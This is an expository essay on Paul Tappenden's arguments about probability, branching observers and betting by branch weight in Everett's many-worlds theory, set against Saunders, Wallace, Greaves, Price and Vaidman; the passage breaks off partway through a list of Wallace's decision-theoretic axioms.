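# Paul Tappenden on probability, uncertainty and evidence in Everett's many-worlds theory

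## What happens to an observer when the world branches

The many-worlds theory of quantum mechanics goes back to the American physicist Hugh Everett III, who proposed in 1957 that a quantum measurement has every result that ordinary physics counts as possible. Each result occurs on its own branch, a course of events effectively cut off from the others, and each branch has its own successor of the observer. The philosopher Paul Tappenden asks what such an observer could mean by calling one result more probable than another, and how the results she sees could be evidence for or against quantum mechanics when all the others occur too. His answer relies on a short interval, which most experimenters never notice, between the measurement and the moment anyone looks at the result. During that interval, an observer could not know which branch she is on. Tappenden argues that she need never actually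 be in that position, because the possibility is enough to justify betting beforehand as though the result were a matter of chance, and to let experiments test the theory.

In a February draft titled *Identity and uncertainty in Everett's multiverse*, Tappenden (2008) offered the idea as a middle way between two positions. Simon Saunders and David Wallace held that an observer can be uncertain before the measurement, while Hilary Greaves and Wayne Myrvold tried to do without uncertainty altogether. Tappenden (2009) deposited the final manuscript under a new title, and the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* published it as *Evidence and Uncertainty in Everett's Multiverse* (2011). In the abstract he endorses the view that uncertainty before the measurement "may be of no relevance" to whether Everett's theory is acceptable as physics. He therefore does not need to settle whether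 an observer can have such uncertainty, although he had already taken a side by then.

### Hydra's measurement

The 2008 draft works through one example. Hydra accepts Everett's theory and knows her quantum mechanics. She is about to measure the spin of an atom along some direction with a Stern–Gerlach apparatus, a magnet that deflects the atom one way or the other, and the result will be UP or DOWN. Physicists describe the atom beforehand as a superposition of two states, each multiplied by a complex number, its amplitude. Suppose the apparatus would register UP if the atom were simply in the up state, and DOWN if it were simply in the down state. The equation that governs quantum states is linear, so a combination going in produces the same combination coming out, as Saunders (2021), in *The Everett Interpretation*, sets out:

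(*a*|up⟩ + *b*|down⟩) |ready⟩ → *a*|up⟩|registers UP⟩ + *b*|down⟩|registers DOWN⟩

When Hydra looks at the apparatus, the same reasoning applies to her. The final state contains one observer who sees UP and another who sees DOWN. Tappenden calls them HydraUP and HydraDOWN.

Textbook quantum mechanics has a second law that applies when someone makes a measurement. The state jumps at random to one of the two terms, and the probability of each is the squared modulus of its amplitude (the Born rule). If |*a*|² is 0.7 and |*b*|² is 0.3, Hydra has a 70% chance of seeing UP. Everett dropped the jump and kept everything else, so both terms remain as existing branches, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

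A branch's weight is relative to the branch it came from. If HydraUP prepares a second atom in the same way and measures it, her successor who sees UP again is on a branch of weight 0.7 relative to HydraUP's, and 0.49 relative to the branch where Hydra began. Tappenden (2019), in *Everettian theory as pure wave mechanics plus a no-collapse probability postulate*, compares a branch to a road that divides into two narrower roads whose widths add up to the original's. In the 2008 draft he calls weight relative cross-section. HydraDOWN's branch has less weight than HydraUP's, but she is no fainter or less real, since she too has a whole body and sees a whole result.

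Decoherence keeps the branches apart. Each term in the state becomes entangled with the air, the light and everything else around the apparatus, and the terms then evolve with almost no effect on one another. Because this happens constantly, a realistic account would contain a vast and indefinite number of branches for each result. Tappenden pretends there are just two, and ignores freak outcomes of very low amplitude.

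Most of the literature now uses Greaves's names for the difficulties with probability in this setting. The incoherence problem is how an outcome could have a probability of 0.7 when Hydra knows that both UP and DOWN will occur, since each then seems to have a probability of 1. Even if someone makes sense of the number, there is still the practical problem of why Hydra should let it guide her before the measurement, for instance when a bookmaker offers her odds on UP. The epistemic problem is how the results that one observer sees could support or undermine the theory, given that if the measurement is repeated a thousand times, every possible sequence of results occurs on some branch. Greaves (2007) argued in *On the Everettian epistemic problem* that solving the practical problem also solves the epistemic one. Franklin (2024), in *A Challenge for Humean Everettians*, still uses this list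 and adds the quantitative problem, which is why the probabilities should have the values that the Born rule gives them.

### Two persons in one body

When the world branches, Hydra has two successors: HydraUP, who sees UP, and HydraDOWN, who sees DOWN. Nothing singles out either of them as the real Hydra. They cannot both be Hydra, because they would then be the same person, yet they see different results. It therefore seems that Hydra should not expect to see anything.

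Philosophers had already met this puzzle in thought experiments about divided brains and faulty teleporters, and David Lewis proposed a solution in 1976. He took a person to be an entire history from birth to death, a four-dimensional "worm" made up of successive temporal parts, or stages. If a history forks, there were two worms all along, and they share their stages up to the fork. Lewis compared them to two roads that share a stretch of tarmac before they part. On this view, a fork separates two people who had shared a body rather than splitting one person in two.

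Lewis thought that two people who share a stage also share any thought that stage has. Saunders and Wallace (2008), in *Branching and Uncertainty*, attributed thoughts and utterances to a person at a time rather than to the stage. Two people who share one brain then have two thoughts, and one sound from one mouth can be two utterances. When Hydra says before the measurement, "I am either HydraUP or HydraDOWN, but I don't know which," two people are speaking and both are right. Neither could find out by thinking harder, since whatever either of them thinks depends on stages they share. Each may know every physical fact about the experiment and still not know which of the two histories is her own. Saunders and Wallace extended the idea to whole worlds, running from the big bang to the end of time, so that Hydra's credence of 0.7 is about which world she is in. They concluded that this solved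 the incoherence problem.

Tappenden's objection appeared in the same issue of the journal. A draft of it, *Saunders and Wallace on Everett and Lewis* (Tappenden 2007), explains the reasoning step by step. He first distinguishes, as linguists do, between who makes an utterance and what its words refer to. "I" refers to the speaker so reliably that the distinction hardly seems to matter, but something has to make the word refer to the speaker. Suppose René, in a world without branching, looks at an apple and says "That apple is green." If people and apples are worms, only one stage of each is present. That is enough to fix the reference, because a stage of René's body produces the sound, a stage of the apple lies in front of him, and each stage belongs to exactly one worm. "This is my body" works in the same way, because the stage that utters "this" belongs only to the speaker's body. Tappenden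 holds that "I" depends on the same link, since only a body shows which person is talking.

Hydra's case before the measurement is different because one stage of one body makes one sound, and that stage belongs to two worms. Nothing in the stage or the sound makes "this" refer to HydraUP's body rather than HydraDOWN's. Tappenden argues that if neither woman can refer to her own body, neither can refer to herself as "I". Saunders and Wallace can count two speakers, but it does not follow that each speaker's "I" refers to that speaker. Tappenden finds no argument in their work for this further assumption.

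Tappenden considers two answers. The first is that the failure of "I" to pick out either woman is exactly the ignorance that Saunders and Wallace wanted. He replies that a person can be ignorant of an answer only if she has asked an intelligible question. Someone who says "That is green" with nothing there to point at is not uncertain about a colour. The second answer appeals to charity, the principle that we should interpret people's words so that most of what they say is true. If the world branches all the time, "I" would fail to refer for everyone on the worm view, so perhaps interpreters should simply let it refer to the speaker. Tappenden responds that charity would require this only if there were no other account of persons on which "I" works normally, and he thinks there is one. The final version of the paper, *Saunders and Wallace on Everett and Lewis* (Tappenden 2008), is more guarded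 than the draft. In its abstract, he describes a central assumption as questionable and calls for further argument to support it.

### The reply, and worlds that do not overlap

Saunders and Wallace (2008) rejected Tappenden's objection in *Saunders and Wallace reply*. They had given rules for what referring words refer to, and saw nothing further to explain. Nobody, they argued, demands a mechanism connecting the phrase "is a hatstand" to all the hatstands. If Tappenden wanted a causal link between a speaker and the word "I", there was one within each world, where everything happens as it would without branching. They suspected that he wanted a link at some deeper level, in whatever the worlds have in common, and they doubted that physics includes any causation there.

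Saunders and Wallace also accused Tappenden of begging the question. They argued that all our knowledge of how "I" refers comes from observing speakers in this universe. If Everett is right, this universe branches, and people have successfully referred to themselves in it since language began, so a theory that implies they fail is wrong about language. Saunders and Wallace wrote of Tappenden's search for deep metaphysical truths, "We wish him luck in his search; he'll need it." They themselves wanted a serviceable semantics.

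This is a strong answer to the claim that "I" breaks down, but a weaker defence of Hydra's uncertainty. Ordinary usage shows that "I" refers to something, though it would also do so if Hydra were one person with two futures. And even if a convenient reading makes a sentence about uncertainty true, Hydra may not be uncertain of anything.

In *Varieties of Divergence*, Tappenden (2010) argued that the reply also gave up the overlap between persons. The objection had relied on a single body-stage that belongs to two people. If stages, bodies and causal links all exist relative to a world, each Hydra has her own stage and the two no longer share one. Tappenden concluded that Saunders and Wallace did not wish to invoke overlapping persons after all, and found it mysterious that they had defended them. He still held that overlap cannot produce uncertainty before a measurement.

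Tappenden did accept that an observer might be uncertain before a measurement if the worlds diverge, meaning that they are distinct from the beginning and match in every detail until the measurement, when they come to differ. Each world then contains one Hydra with one future, so "I" has only one candidate, and she can sensibly wonder whether hers is an UP world or a DOWN world. Tappenden (2019), in *Everett's Multiverse and the World as Wavefunction*, illustrates the contrast with a river that reaches the sea through an estuary. The river splits if water is a continuous substance, but if water consists of particles, each one follows a single course to the sea and nothing splits. The physicist David Deutsch had proposed a scheme of the second kind in 1985, but he had to add an axiom to quantum theory, that the world consists of a continuously infinite set of universes with a measure on it.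 Saunders argued in an essay of 2010, reprinted as *Chance in the Everett interpretation* (2016), that no addition is needed because the existing mathematics can be read either way. Tappenden wrote that this was important if correct. He wrote this in June 2010, when the journal had accepted his own paper but not yet printed it, which fits with the paper's abstract, which leaves open whether there is uncertainty beforehand.

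Tappenden later became more doubtful. In the estuary paper he asks what could make exactly similar worlds diverge if no chance process operates in any of them. He also suspects that the problem with pointing returns. A customer can point to the coin she hands over at the bank, but not to the particular euro it adds to her balance. Hydra's "this apparatus" may likewise fail to pick out one apparatus when endless matching worlds contain one just like it. Saunders still holds his position. In his 2021 chapter he concedes that talk of persons who differ only in their futures "may seem like a cheat", but answers that they need not be able to pick themselves out at the present moment, because human agency extends over time. Tappenden remarks that no experiment could settle the matter, since both sides accept the same physics.

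### Expecting to see each result

The 2008 draft sets overlap aside and builds on another theory of persons, which the American philosopher Ted Sider published in 1996 and developed in a 2001 book, without quantum mechanics in mind. On his stage theory, a person is a momentary stage, and the long history that Lewis called a person is a series of different persons in a special relation to one another.

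Sider took the counterpart relation from Lewis's treatment of possibility. According to Lewis, Tappenden might have been blond because he has a blond counterpart in another possible world, someone suitably like him but not identical with him. Sider treats time the same way. Tappenden once stole apples as a boy. For Sider, he is not identical with that boy, but he *was* the boy because the boy is his past counterpart. People also have future counterparts, whom they *will be*, and the theory allows a person to have more than one at a time.

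Hydra therefore has two future counterparts when the results come in. She will be HydraUP and so will see UP, and she will be HydraDOWN and so will see DOWN. It does not follow that she will see both together, because no single counterpart sees both. We reason the same way about possibility, since someone who could have been born in Rome and could have been born in Oslo could not have been born in both. Greaves, who had already brought temporal counterparts into the debate about Everett in 2004, described Hydra's attitude as expecting each result.

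The difficulty with "I" also disappears. Before the measurement there is one stage, and therefore one person with one body making one utterance, and "I" refers to her. Apparatus has counterparts just as people do, so HydraUP can truly say that the device now showing UP was the one she prepared, and HydraDOWN can say the same of the device showing DOWN.

Tappenden admits in his 2019 paper on wave mechanics that the theory has some odd consequences. A man in prison is never the same person as the man who committed the crime, but he was that man, which may be all that punishment requires. Anyone who has sat alone in a room for an hour has been a long succession of momentary persons. These consequences concern how to count persons, and a reader may accept them.

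The claim that Hydra will not be HydraUP and HydraDOWN together has a more serious gap. Her brain evolves into a superposition of two brains, one that records UP and one that records DOWN, and Tappenden counts that superposition as a single later counterpart of her earlier brain. By the same reasoning, HydraUP and HydraDOWN together could be a counterpart of Hydra, who would then have to expect to become two people with contradictory experiences. In the 2008 draft, Tappenden states only that she will not be one person seeing both. By 2019 he regarded this as a problem that nobody had addressed. His solution was to distinguish minds by what they think and perceive, and brains by where they are. No one mind perceives UP and DOWN together, so Hydra cannot become such a mind. The solution is part of a larger theory, on which two identical brains in different galaxies would share a single mind,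 and Tappenden calls that proposal bizarre.

### Why Parfit is not enough

Some of Everett's defenders thought they could avoid the question of who Hydra will be. Derek Parfit had argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is physical and psychological continuity with someone in the future, rather than identity, and a person who divides has that continuity with both successors. David Papineau suggested that this idea could be applied to Everett's theory. Greaves used it to explain why Hydra should care about what happens on each branch, and from there she developed the caring measure, her proposal that an agent should care about branches in proportion to their weights.

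Tappenden objects in the 2008 draft that what matters in Parfit's sense is wholly impersonal. Suppose Hydra cares about a book she is planning to write. Parfit can assure her that HydraUP and HydraDOWN will both want to write it, so she can be at least as confident that the book will exist as she would be without branching. But this gives her no reason to expect any experiences of her own after the measurement. An experimenter needs such a reason, because she has to be able to think that she will look at the apparatus and see a result.

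A follower of Parfit could object that stage theory only redescribes the continuity Parfit was talking about, giving it a more comforting name by saying that Hydra "will be" HydraUP. The objection has some force, because the physical and psychological facts are the same on either account. But stage theory also justifies describing those facts in the first person and the future tense. This matters for Tappenden's purposes, since a theory of observation has to make sense of sentences like "I will see UP".

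The objection is more serious for Greaves, who relied on both Parfit and temporal counterparts. If Hydra will be each of her successors, she cares about what happens to them for the ordinary reason that it will happen to her. Hydra then doesn't need Parfit's account of concern, and she loses whatever support it gave to dividing that concern between branches. In the draft she also expects each result with certainty, although Tappenden has since concluded, in *Set Theory and Many Worlds* (2023), that an observer who splits is uncertain beforehand. An observer who is certain of seeing UP and equally certain of seeing DOWN still needs a reason to treat 0.7 differently from 0.3 when she bets.

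## Why the observer should bet by branch weight before the measurement

An observer in Everett's world can be ignorant of a measurement's result in the ordinary way once the measurement is over. The physicist Lev Vaidman made this point in *On Schizophrenic Experiences of the Neutron* (1998) with a story about a neutron that can think. The neutron takes a sleeping pill and passes through a beam splitter, a device that sends it along two paths at once, with a detector at the end of each. It wakes up inside a detector and, before opening its eyes, wonders which one. By then there are two neutrons, each wondering the same thing. Each may know the complete quantum state of the universe and still not know the answer, because it doesn't know where in that universe it is. An outsider can't share this ignorance, because he can only identify one of the neutrons by naming its detector.

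Tappenden replaces the pill with a blindfold. Hydra puts it on before her measurement and keeps it on for a while afterwards. She cannot see the apparatus, but decoherence still occurs, so she divides into HydraUP and HydraDOWN as before, and neither woman knows which she is. Saunders and Wallace wanted Hydra to have this kind of uncertainty before the measurement, but the word "I" caused problems for their account. After the measurement there are two bodies on two branches, and each woman's question about her own branch has a definite answer.

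Vaidman proposed that when a branch of weight μ divides, an observer who does not yet know which resulting branch she is on should assign probability μᵢ/μ to being on the one with weight μᵢ. Tappenden calls this the Born–Vaidman rule. If the UP and DOWN branches have weights 0.7 and 0.3, HydraUP and HydraDOWN should each be 70% confident that she will see UP when she takes off her blindfold. Unlike the ordinary Born rule, which gives probabilities for future events, this rule concerns what a person should believe about her present surroundings. Others have tried to derive it, but Tappenden takes it as a premise and thinks it is no less secure than the Born rule in a theory where the quantum state really does collapse.

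### The bet

Hydra has to place her bets before the measurement, when she has no such ignorance. Tappenden therefore starts with the blindfolded women and reasons back to Hydra's case in three steps. He sets the weights of UP and DOWN at one half each.

1. After the measurement, a bookmaker offers each blindfolded woman three-to-one on UP. Each has a credence of one half that she is on the UP branch, so both want the bet.
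2. Now the bookmaker will pay HydraUP only if Hydra put down the stake before the measurement. Hydra knows that both women, while blindfolded, would consider the bet a good one and would regret it if she had not paid. This gives her a good reason to pay.
3. Finally, the terms are the same but nobody wears a blindfold. HydraUP is happy to have won and HydraDOWN is sorry to have lost. A rational gambler can regret losing a good bet, but not having accepted it, and HydraDOWN would have thought this bet good if she had been ignorant of the result. Hydra still has her reason to pay.

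Bookmakers usually use "three-to-one" to mean that a winner gets back her stake plus three times that amount. For a stake *s*, the expected gain is ½ × 3*s* − ½ × *s* = *s*. It is unclear from the draft whether the payout includes the returned stake. If it does, the winner's profit is 2*s* and the expected gain is ½*s*, so the bet is worth taking either way.

Because the weights are equal, the example would come out the same if Hydra ignored weight and counted two branches. For a general weight *w* on UP, the expected gain at the bookmaker's odds is 3*ws* − (1 − *w*)*s*, or (4*w* − 1)*s*, which is positive only if *w* is more than a quarter. At a weight of 0.2, both blindfolded women should turn the bet down under the Born–Vaidman rule, although someone who counted the two branches equally would still take it.

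Tappenden concludes that Hydra should bet as if the result were a matter of chance. He compares her to a gambler betting on a machine whose starting conditions determine its result, with no relevant branching. The gambler does not know those conditions, so she bets on her best estimate. Hydra should bet as this gambler would if the gambler's credences matched the branch weights.

The remark about regret in step 3 is true of ordinary gamblers, but it presupposes that the bet was good when the gambler accepted it. Whether an ordinary bet is good depends on what the gambler did not know at the time. In the 2008 draft, Hydra is certain that she will see each result, so no such ignorance makes her bet good. Step 3 depends on the judgement reached in step 2 and extends it to women who are never ignorant.

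### Too late and too easy to avoid

The philosopher of physics David Albert had already complained about Vaidman's idea. *Transcript discussion Albert* (2007) records an exchange after one of Albert's talks. A questioner, apparently Vaidman, took Albert to have said that the uncertainty is avoidable and comes too late. The questioner denied that it is avoidable, because in every quantum experiment the branching happens much faster than conscious thought. Albert accepted this, but replied that there would still be no period when the experimenter is saying to herself "I wonder what's going on". If she has to bet before the measurement, it is hard to see how ignorance that begins afterwards could help her.

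Carroll and Sebens base their own derivation of the Born rule on this brief interval between decoherence and the moment when the observer registers the result. Tappenden's argument works even if the interval is too short for anyone to wonder about the result. An experimenter who looks at once avoids being uncertain, but she could have worn a blindfold, and step 3 relies only on that possibility. In the abstract of the final version, Tappenden therefore gives the essential role to the "very possibility" of this uncertainty. The ignorance would come only after the bet, but that doesn't matter because Hydra can foresee it before she bets.

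Vaidman (2025), in *Probability of self-location in the framework of the many-worlds interpretation*, credits Tappenden with the point that the possibility of wearing a blindfold is enough. He adds that blindfolding observers could hardly change the statistics of their results, partly because such an effect might allow faster-than-light signals. But he denies that a blindfold produces two observers. He takes an observer to be the part of a brain that supports her present awareness, together with its location. Until news of the result reaches that part, there is one Hydra in one place, and she has no branch of her own to be ignorant about. Vaidman would instead have the sleeping observer moved to one place if the result is UP and another if it is DOWN. Tappenden could adopt this change, since Hydra might have arranged for an assistant to carry her to one of two rooms just as she might have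 worn a blindfold, but the imagined case would then be less like the experiment she actually performs.

### Olives and chocolate

Hilary Greaves thought that an Everettian could explain the same bets without uncertainty. In *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* (2003), she argued that people can be uncertain only if they believe there is a fact they do not know. Before the measurement, Hydra knows that she will see UP and that she will see DOWN, and there is no other fact for her to know.

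Standard decision theory seems to need uncertainty. It describes an agent who does not know which of several states the world is in, and values an act *A* by adding up how good its consequence would be in each state *s*, multiplied by the probability of that state:

value of *A* = Σ *p*(*s*) × *U*(*A*(*s*))

Greaves keeps the formula but reinterprets its terms. The states become branches, all of which will exist, and *p*(*s*) becomes the agent's "caring measure", the degree to which the agent cares about what happens on a branch. Greaves holds that a rational agent's caring measure equals the branch weights. Wallace used the name "fission programme" for the general approach, in which an observer divides and expects each result.

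In Greaves's example, someone decides whether to sign a form before a spin measurement. If she signs, her spin-up successor will have to eat olives, which she hates, and her spin-down successor will get chocolate. If she does not sign, nobody eats anything. Suppose that olives, hunger and chocolate are worth −1, 0 and 1 to her. With weights of 0.7 for spin-up and 0.3 for spin-down, signing is worth −0.7 + 0.3 = −0.4, so she should refuse. With the weights reversed, signing would be worth 0.4, so she should sign. Greaves says she would then sign because she cares more about her spin-down successor. Her successors could also be ignorant of the outcome and more confident of chocolate than of olives, but Greaves considers this irrelevant.

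Tappenden wants to turn this thought "on its head". In his view, Hydra appears to care about her futures in proportion to their weights because she could be uncertain, in those futures, about which one she was in. The two accounts recommend the same choices, so nothing Hydra does could show which is right. Greaves is surely right that someone who hates olives objects to the olives and not to being briefly uncertain. Tappenden can agree that Hydra minds the olives because she will taste them, and hold that her possible uncertainty only determines how heavily she should count them against the chocolate.

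That weighting needs an explanation. The philosopher David Papineau, who commented on Albert's talk, distinguished two kinds of caring. The kind that goes with wanting something is up to each person, while the kind that goes with expecting something should respond to how the world is. Greaves's measure has to be the second kind. Albert imagined a man who gives more weight to what happens to him on branches where he is fatter. The man does not prefer being fat. According to *Transcript discussion Albert*, he would be indifferent if offered a straight choice between a fat future and a thin one. If weighting is purely a matter of concern, it is hard to say what mistake he is making.

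An observer who cares more about branches where she is fatter is easier to criticise if the weighting has to come from beliefs her successors could hold. A blindfolded successor who thought she was probably on the branch where she was fatter would be making a claim about her surroundings, and we could ask what reason she had for it. But we can ask the same of a successor who thinks she is probably on the branch of greater weight. Tappenden answers with the Born–Vaidman rule, which is a premise. Greaves is prepared, if necessary, to treat caring about successors in proportion to branch weight as a basic part of rationality. Both start from something unexplained, but Tappenden's starting point has the advantage of being a rule about belief under ignorance, where people already expect probabilities.

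### Deferring to later selves

Step 2 resembles an argument from the Reflection Principle, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. According to this principle, a person's credence in a claim *A*, on the supposition that her later credence in it will be *r*, should itself be *r*:

*P*now(*A* | *P*later(*A*) = *r*) = *r*

Greaves points out that Hydra cannot, before the measurement, adopt the credence of 0.7 that both blindfolded women will have after it. The women are wondering "Am I on the UP branch?", but before the measurement Hydra is on neither branch, so she has no such question to be uncertain about. Her case therefore differs from an ordinary forecast, where if I am sure that tomorrow I shall be 70% confident of rain at the weekend, I should be 70% confident today.

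Wallace had hinted in 2002 at an argument that used a principle about decisions instead. If someone rationally decides on a strategy for later and learns nothing relevant in the meantime, it is rational for her to stick to it. Hydra's plans should therefore agree with the choices her ignorant successors would rationally make. Greaves accepted that this argument succeeds, though she thought it hid the real reason for the bets. Wallace himself was lukewarm, noting that Adam Elga had challenged such principles with a puzzle about a woman who wakes up not knowing what day it is. In a later paper, which Tappenden quotes, Wallace called the appeal to Vaidman's uncertainty "the only promising means to salvage the fission program" but did not find it wholly satisfactory.

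Tappenden claims that his argument is specific to Hydra's case and assumes no general principle of this sort. He is right about van Fraassen's principle, because Hydra only pays a stake and never adopts anyone's credences. But step 2 infers what Hydra should do now from what two later women would want, and inferences like that can fail. Ulysses, whom van Fraassen discussed in 1995, knew that he would want to steer towards the Sirens once he heard them sing, and he rightly told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him. A defender of step 2 has to say how Hydra differs from Ulysses, and the answer is presumably that her successors are rational, remember everything she knew and want what she wants. That answer relies on a general rule about which later selves' wishes should guide a person now. The rule is modest and many people would accept it, but the argument depends on it.

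Hydra also cannot reason that the bet will leave both women better off, because HydraDOWN will lose the stake. The women share only a wish that each would have while ignorant, and neither ever has it, because in step 3 they are not ignorant. People do not normally defer to what they would have wanted if they had known less. For example, a gambler who has read that a horse is lame does not bet on it just because she would have done so if she had not read the report.

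Tappenden has a better answer than his draft spells out. The gambler could use the report when she placed her bet, but Hydra could not have used what her successors learn by looking, because before the measurement there is no fact about which of their branches she is on. Afterwards one successor learns that she is on the UP branch and the other that she is on the DOWN branch, and Hydra has to make a single decision for both. Suppose also that the blindfold stays on for only a second. If Hydra should pay in that case but not when her successors look at once, the value of her bet depends on a delay that changes neither the payouts nor the weights, which would be strange. But this reply relies on another general principle, that such a delay doesn't affect what a bet is worth.

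In his later paper on wave mechanics, Tappenden posits that relative branch weight is objective probability and assumes that people should match their credences to it. Hydra can then assign credences of 0.7 and 0.3 to her future observations without consulting any successors. He still cites his 2011 article to support the view that an observer who divides does not need uncertainty beforehand.

### Real pain on a branch of low weight

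Six days before the date on Tappenden's draft, the philosopher Huw Price posted *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2008), in which he questioned whether branch weights should guide decisions at all. He criticized Deutsch, Wallace and Greaves, arguing that rationality does not oblige anyone to discount what happens on a branch because its weight is low. He did not argue that every branch deserves equal weight, which would require a definite number of branches.

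In a world without branching, people accept small risks of terrible outcomes because they are confident that the victims will never exist. Price calls this the Credence–Existence Link. It fails in Everett's world, where the victims exist however low the weight of their branch. Price writes that if someone suffers on a low-weight branch so that others can enjoy themselves elsewhere, "it is real pain, despite its weight".

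Tappenden illustrates this with a swimmer who loses his right leg to a shark at Bondi Beach. A clinic offers to make a mirror-image copy of his left leg and attach it, and he is willing to accept the small risks of surgery. Then he learns that the surgeons will copy his whole body, take the leg from the copy and leave a legless man in another ward. He is now much less happy to go ahead, and hearing that the other ward is on a branch of very low weight does not reassure him.

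Price also objects to adding up gains and losses across branches, whatever their weights. A decision in Everett's world affects a group of people, and maximizing a sum is not the only fair way to treat a group. A parent might rather leave $1,000 to each of seven children than $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the last, even though nobody does worse under the second will. An Everettian might similarly refuse to let any successor fall below some minimum for the sake of modest benefits to the rest. Greaves replied that the successors, unlike the children, are all the agent herself. Price answered that only the agent at the time of the decision matters, and that she may care about whomever she likes.

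Price's earlier paper, *Probability in the Everett World*, introduced a character called Heretic, who treats two equally weighted results as if their weights were one third and two thirds. She can do this consistently, and Price asks what she would be getting wrong. Tappenden can reply that her blindfolded successors would have credences that break the Born–Vaidman rule, but this reply depends on how well the rule itself is justified.

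The case of the swimmer is harder for Tappenden. Suppose the operation leaves a man with two good legs on a branch of weight 0.99 and a man with none on a branch of weight 0.01. While both are still under their blankets, each can be 99% confident that he has two legs. If each cares only about his own legs, each is glad that the swimmer signed the consent form, and Price's objection does not apply to them. Each can be confident about which man he is without believing that the other is unreal. But each is certain that a legless man exists, and if he cares about that man, not knowing which man he is gives him no reason to discount the suffering.

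The swimmer will be both men after the operation. Price considers someone who is planning for a group of children and then learns that he will be reincarnated as one of them, with that child's preferences. This person may expect to care about only one child later, but that gives him no reason to stop caring about all of them now. Similarly, each of Hydra's successors wants to win on her own branch, while Hydra has an interest in both. If so, her successors do not want quite what she wants, so they fail one of the conditions that were supposed to distinguish her from Ulysses.

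For a small bet this hardly matters. Hydra can accept one successor being slightly poorer, and if she has no other concerns, she has a reason to bet by weight. If a bet would badly hurt one successor, the argument does not show that refusing it would be irrational. Tappenden writes that all commentators on Everett would think something was seriously wrong if Hydra were not inclined to bet in the usual way. But Price, for one, denies that rationality requires her to bet that way.

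Price also objects to theories that base decisions on what the agent will experience, because people on their deathbeds make good decisions about a future they will not see. If Hydra is dying and wonders whether to stake her savings, for her daughter's benefit, on a measurement that will take place after her death, she will have no successor to wear the blindfold. Greaves's measure still applies, because Hydra can care about branches on which she is dead. Tappenden could put the blindfold on the daughter instead, but then Hydra would be deferring to another person's wishes rather than her own.

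## Why credences should equal branch weights

Unless the weights are equal, Hydra's bets can depend on whether she weights the branches or counts them. Suppose that UP has a weight of 0.7 and DOWN has 0.3, and that a bookmaker takes a stake of 1 on DOWN and pays back 3 in all if DOWN comes up, so that a winner gains 2 and a loser loses 1. A blindfolded successor who follows the Born–Vaidman rule values this bet at

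0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1

and turns it down. But she might reason that she is one of two women and cannot tell which. If she therefore gives each branch a credence of one half, she values the bet at

0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = +0.5

and wants it. Tappenden's argument about regret works equally well with either number, so it cannot tell Hydra whether to put down the stake.

Tappenden is partly right that the Born–Vaidman rule is as secure a postulate as the Born rule is in a collapse theory. A collapse theory doesn't explain why the state jumps with those particular probabilities, or why a person's credences should match the objective chances, a requirement David Lewis called the Principal Principle. But a blindfolded observer in a collapsing world has no reason to choose one half, because she knows that there is only one result and that UP had a 70% chance of being it. In Everett's world both women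 exist, and many philosophers accept a rule that someone who could be either should assign one half to being each. Tappenden (2017), in *Objective Probability and the Mind-Body Relation*, conceded that his postulate had dismissed this rule "by fiat".

### Counting branches

The rule is a principle of indifference, which Adam Elga defended in 2004 with a story about Dr Evil. Dr Evil is in his base on the moon when he learns that philosophers on Earth have made an exact copy of him and the base. Since the two men have identical experiences, Elga concludes that each should be 50% confident that he is on the moon. Sebens and Carroll (2015) explain in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* that if the same rule applied to quantum branches, Everett's theory would disagree with textbook quantum mechanics whenever the branches had unequal weights.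 Existing experiments would then already have refuted the theory.

They argue against counting branches with a case they call Once-or-Twice. Alice's device measures a particle whose UP and DOWN branches have equal weight, and she does not look at the result. Bob's device then measures a second particle, but only on the UP branch, which divides in two, so there are now three branches. If Alice counts branches, her credence in DOWN falls from one half to one third, although nothing has happened to her, her particle or her device. If she uses branch weights, it stays at one half.

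Saunders, following Wallace, thinks this shift makes counting incoherent. Bob's measurement cannot turn a DOWN result into an UP result, so if UP had a probability of one half before the measurement, the probability calculus requires the same probability afterwards. Sebens and Carroll don't regard the shift itself as a refutation, since Elga's rule often produces such shifts when someone makes new copies of a person. A different counting rule avoids the shift by sharing probability equally at each division and never recounting. But that rule also disagrees with the Born rule, and Saunders reports that it would allow faster-than-light signals.

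A more basic difficulty with counting branches is that there is no definite number of them. Saunders points out that heat, light and moving air cause branching as soon as someone opens the laboratory door. If we count only branches with nonzero amplitude, a minute change in the quantum state can alter the total enormously. This is a good reason not to count branches, but Hydra could accept it and conclude that no particular credence is correct. A defender of the Born–Vaidman rule therefore still has to argue for setting credences by weight.

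### Deutsch and Wallace on equal bets

David Deutsch published an argument for the weights in 1999, and Wallace later strengthened it. They consider Hydra before the measurement and ask which bets a rational agent would prefer. Suppose the amplitudes of UP and DOWN are *a* and *b*, and Hydra can choose a bet that pays a prize on UP or one that pays the same prize on DOWN. The two bets lead to different states:

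Bet on UP: *a*|UP⟩|prize⟩ + *b*|DOWN⟩|no prize⟩

Bet on DOWN: *a*|UP⟩|no prize⟩ + *b*|DOWN⟩|prize⟩

Suppose Hydra's successors erase every record of the spin and keep only the prize, or the lack of one. The bet on UP leaves a prize with amplitude *a* and no prize with amplitude *b*, while the bet on DOWN reverses the amplitudes. If *a* equals *b*, the two final states are identical. Hydra then has no reason to prefer either bet, so she treats UP and DOWN as equally probable. A theory with a single outcome has no such symmetry, because one bet wins and the other loses.

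Unequal weights need one more step. If UP has weight 2/3 and DOWN has 1/3, their amplitudes are √(2/3) and √(1/3). Let a second device on the UP branch measure another particle, with equal weights for its two results. The UP branch divides into two, each with amplitude

√(2/3) × √(1/2) = √(1/3)

There are now three branches, each of weight 1/3. By the symmetry argument, Hydra should treat them alike, and two of them are UP branches, so her credence in UP should be 2/3. In the same way, she can divide weights of 0.7 and 0.3 into seven and three branches, each of weight 0.1. Further continuity axioms cover weights that cannot be written as fractions.

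Someone who counts branches will say that the second device has changed the question. Before it operated there was one branch of each kind, and afterwards UP had two out of three. Wallace excludes this reply with one of his axioms. Steeger and Read, in *Everettian chance in no uncertain terms*, list ten in all, of which six bear on the case of equal weights:

- Hydra can rank all the acts open to her.
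- She prefers a plan if her successors will prefer the way it continues (diachronic consistency).
- She does not care about microscopic differences that make no difference to her.
- She does not care about branching that leaves her successors' rewards unchanged (branching indifference).
- Her preferences depend only on the physical state that her act produces.
- Her successors are able to erase the record of a result and keep the reward.

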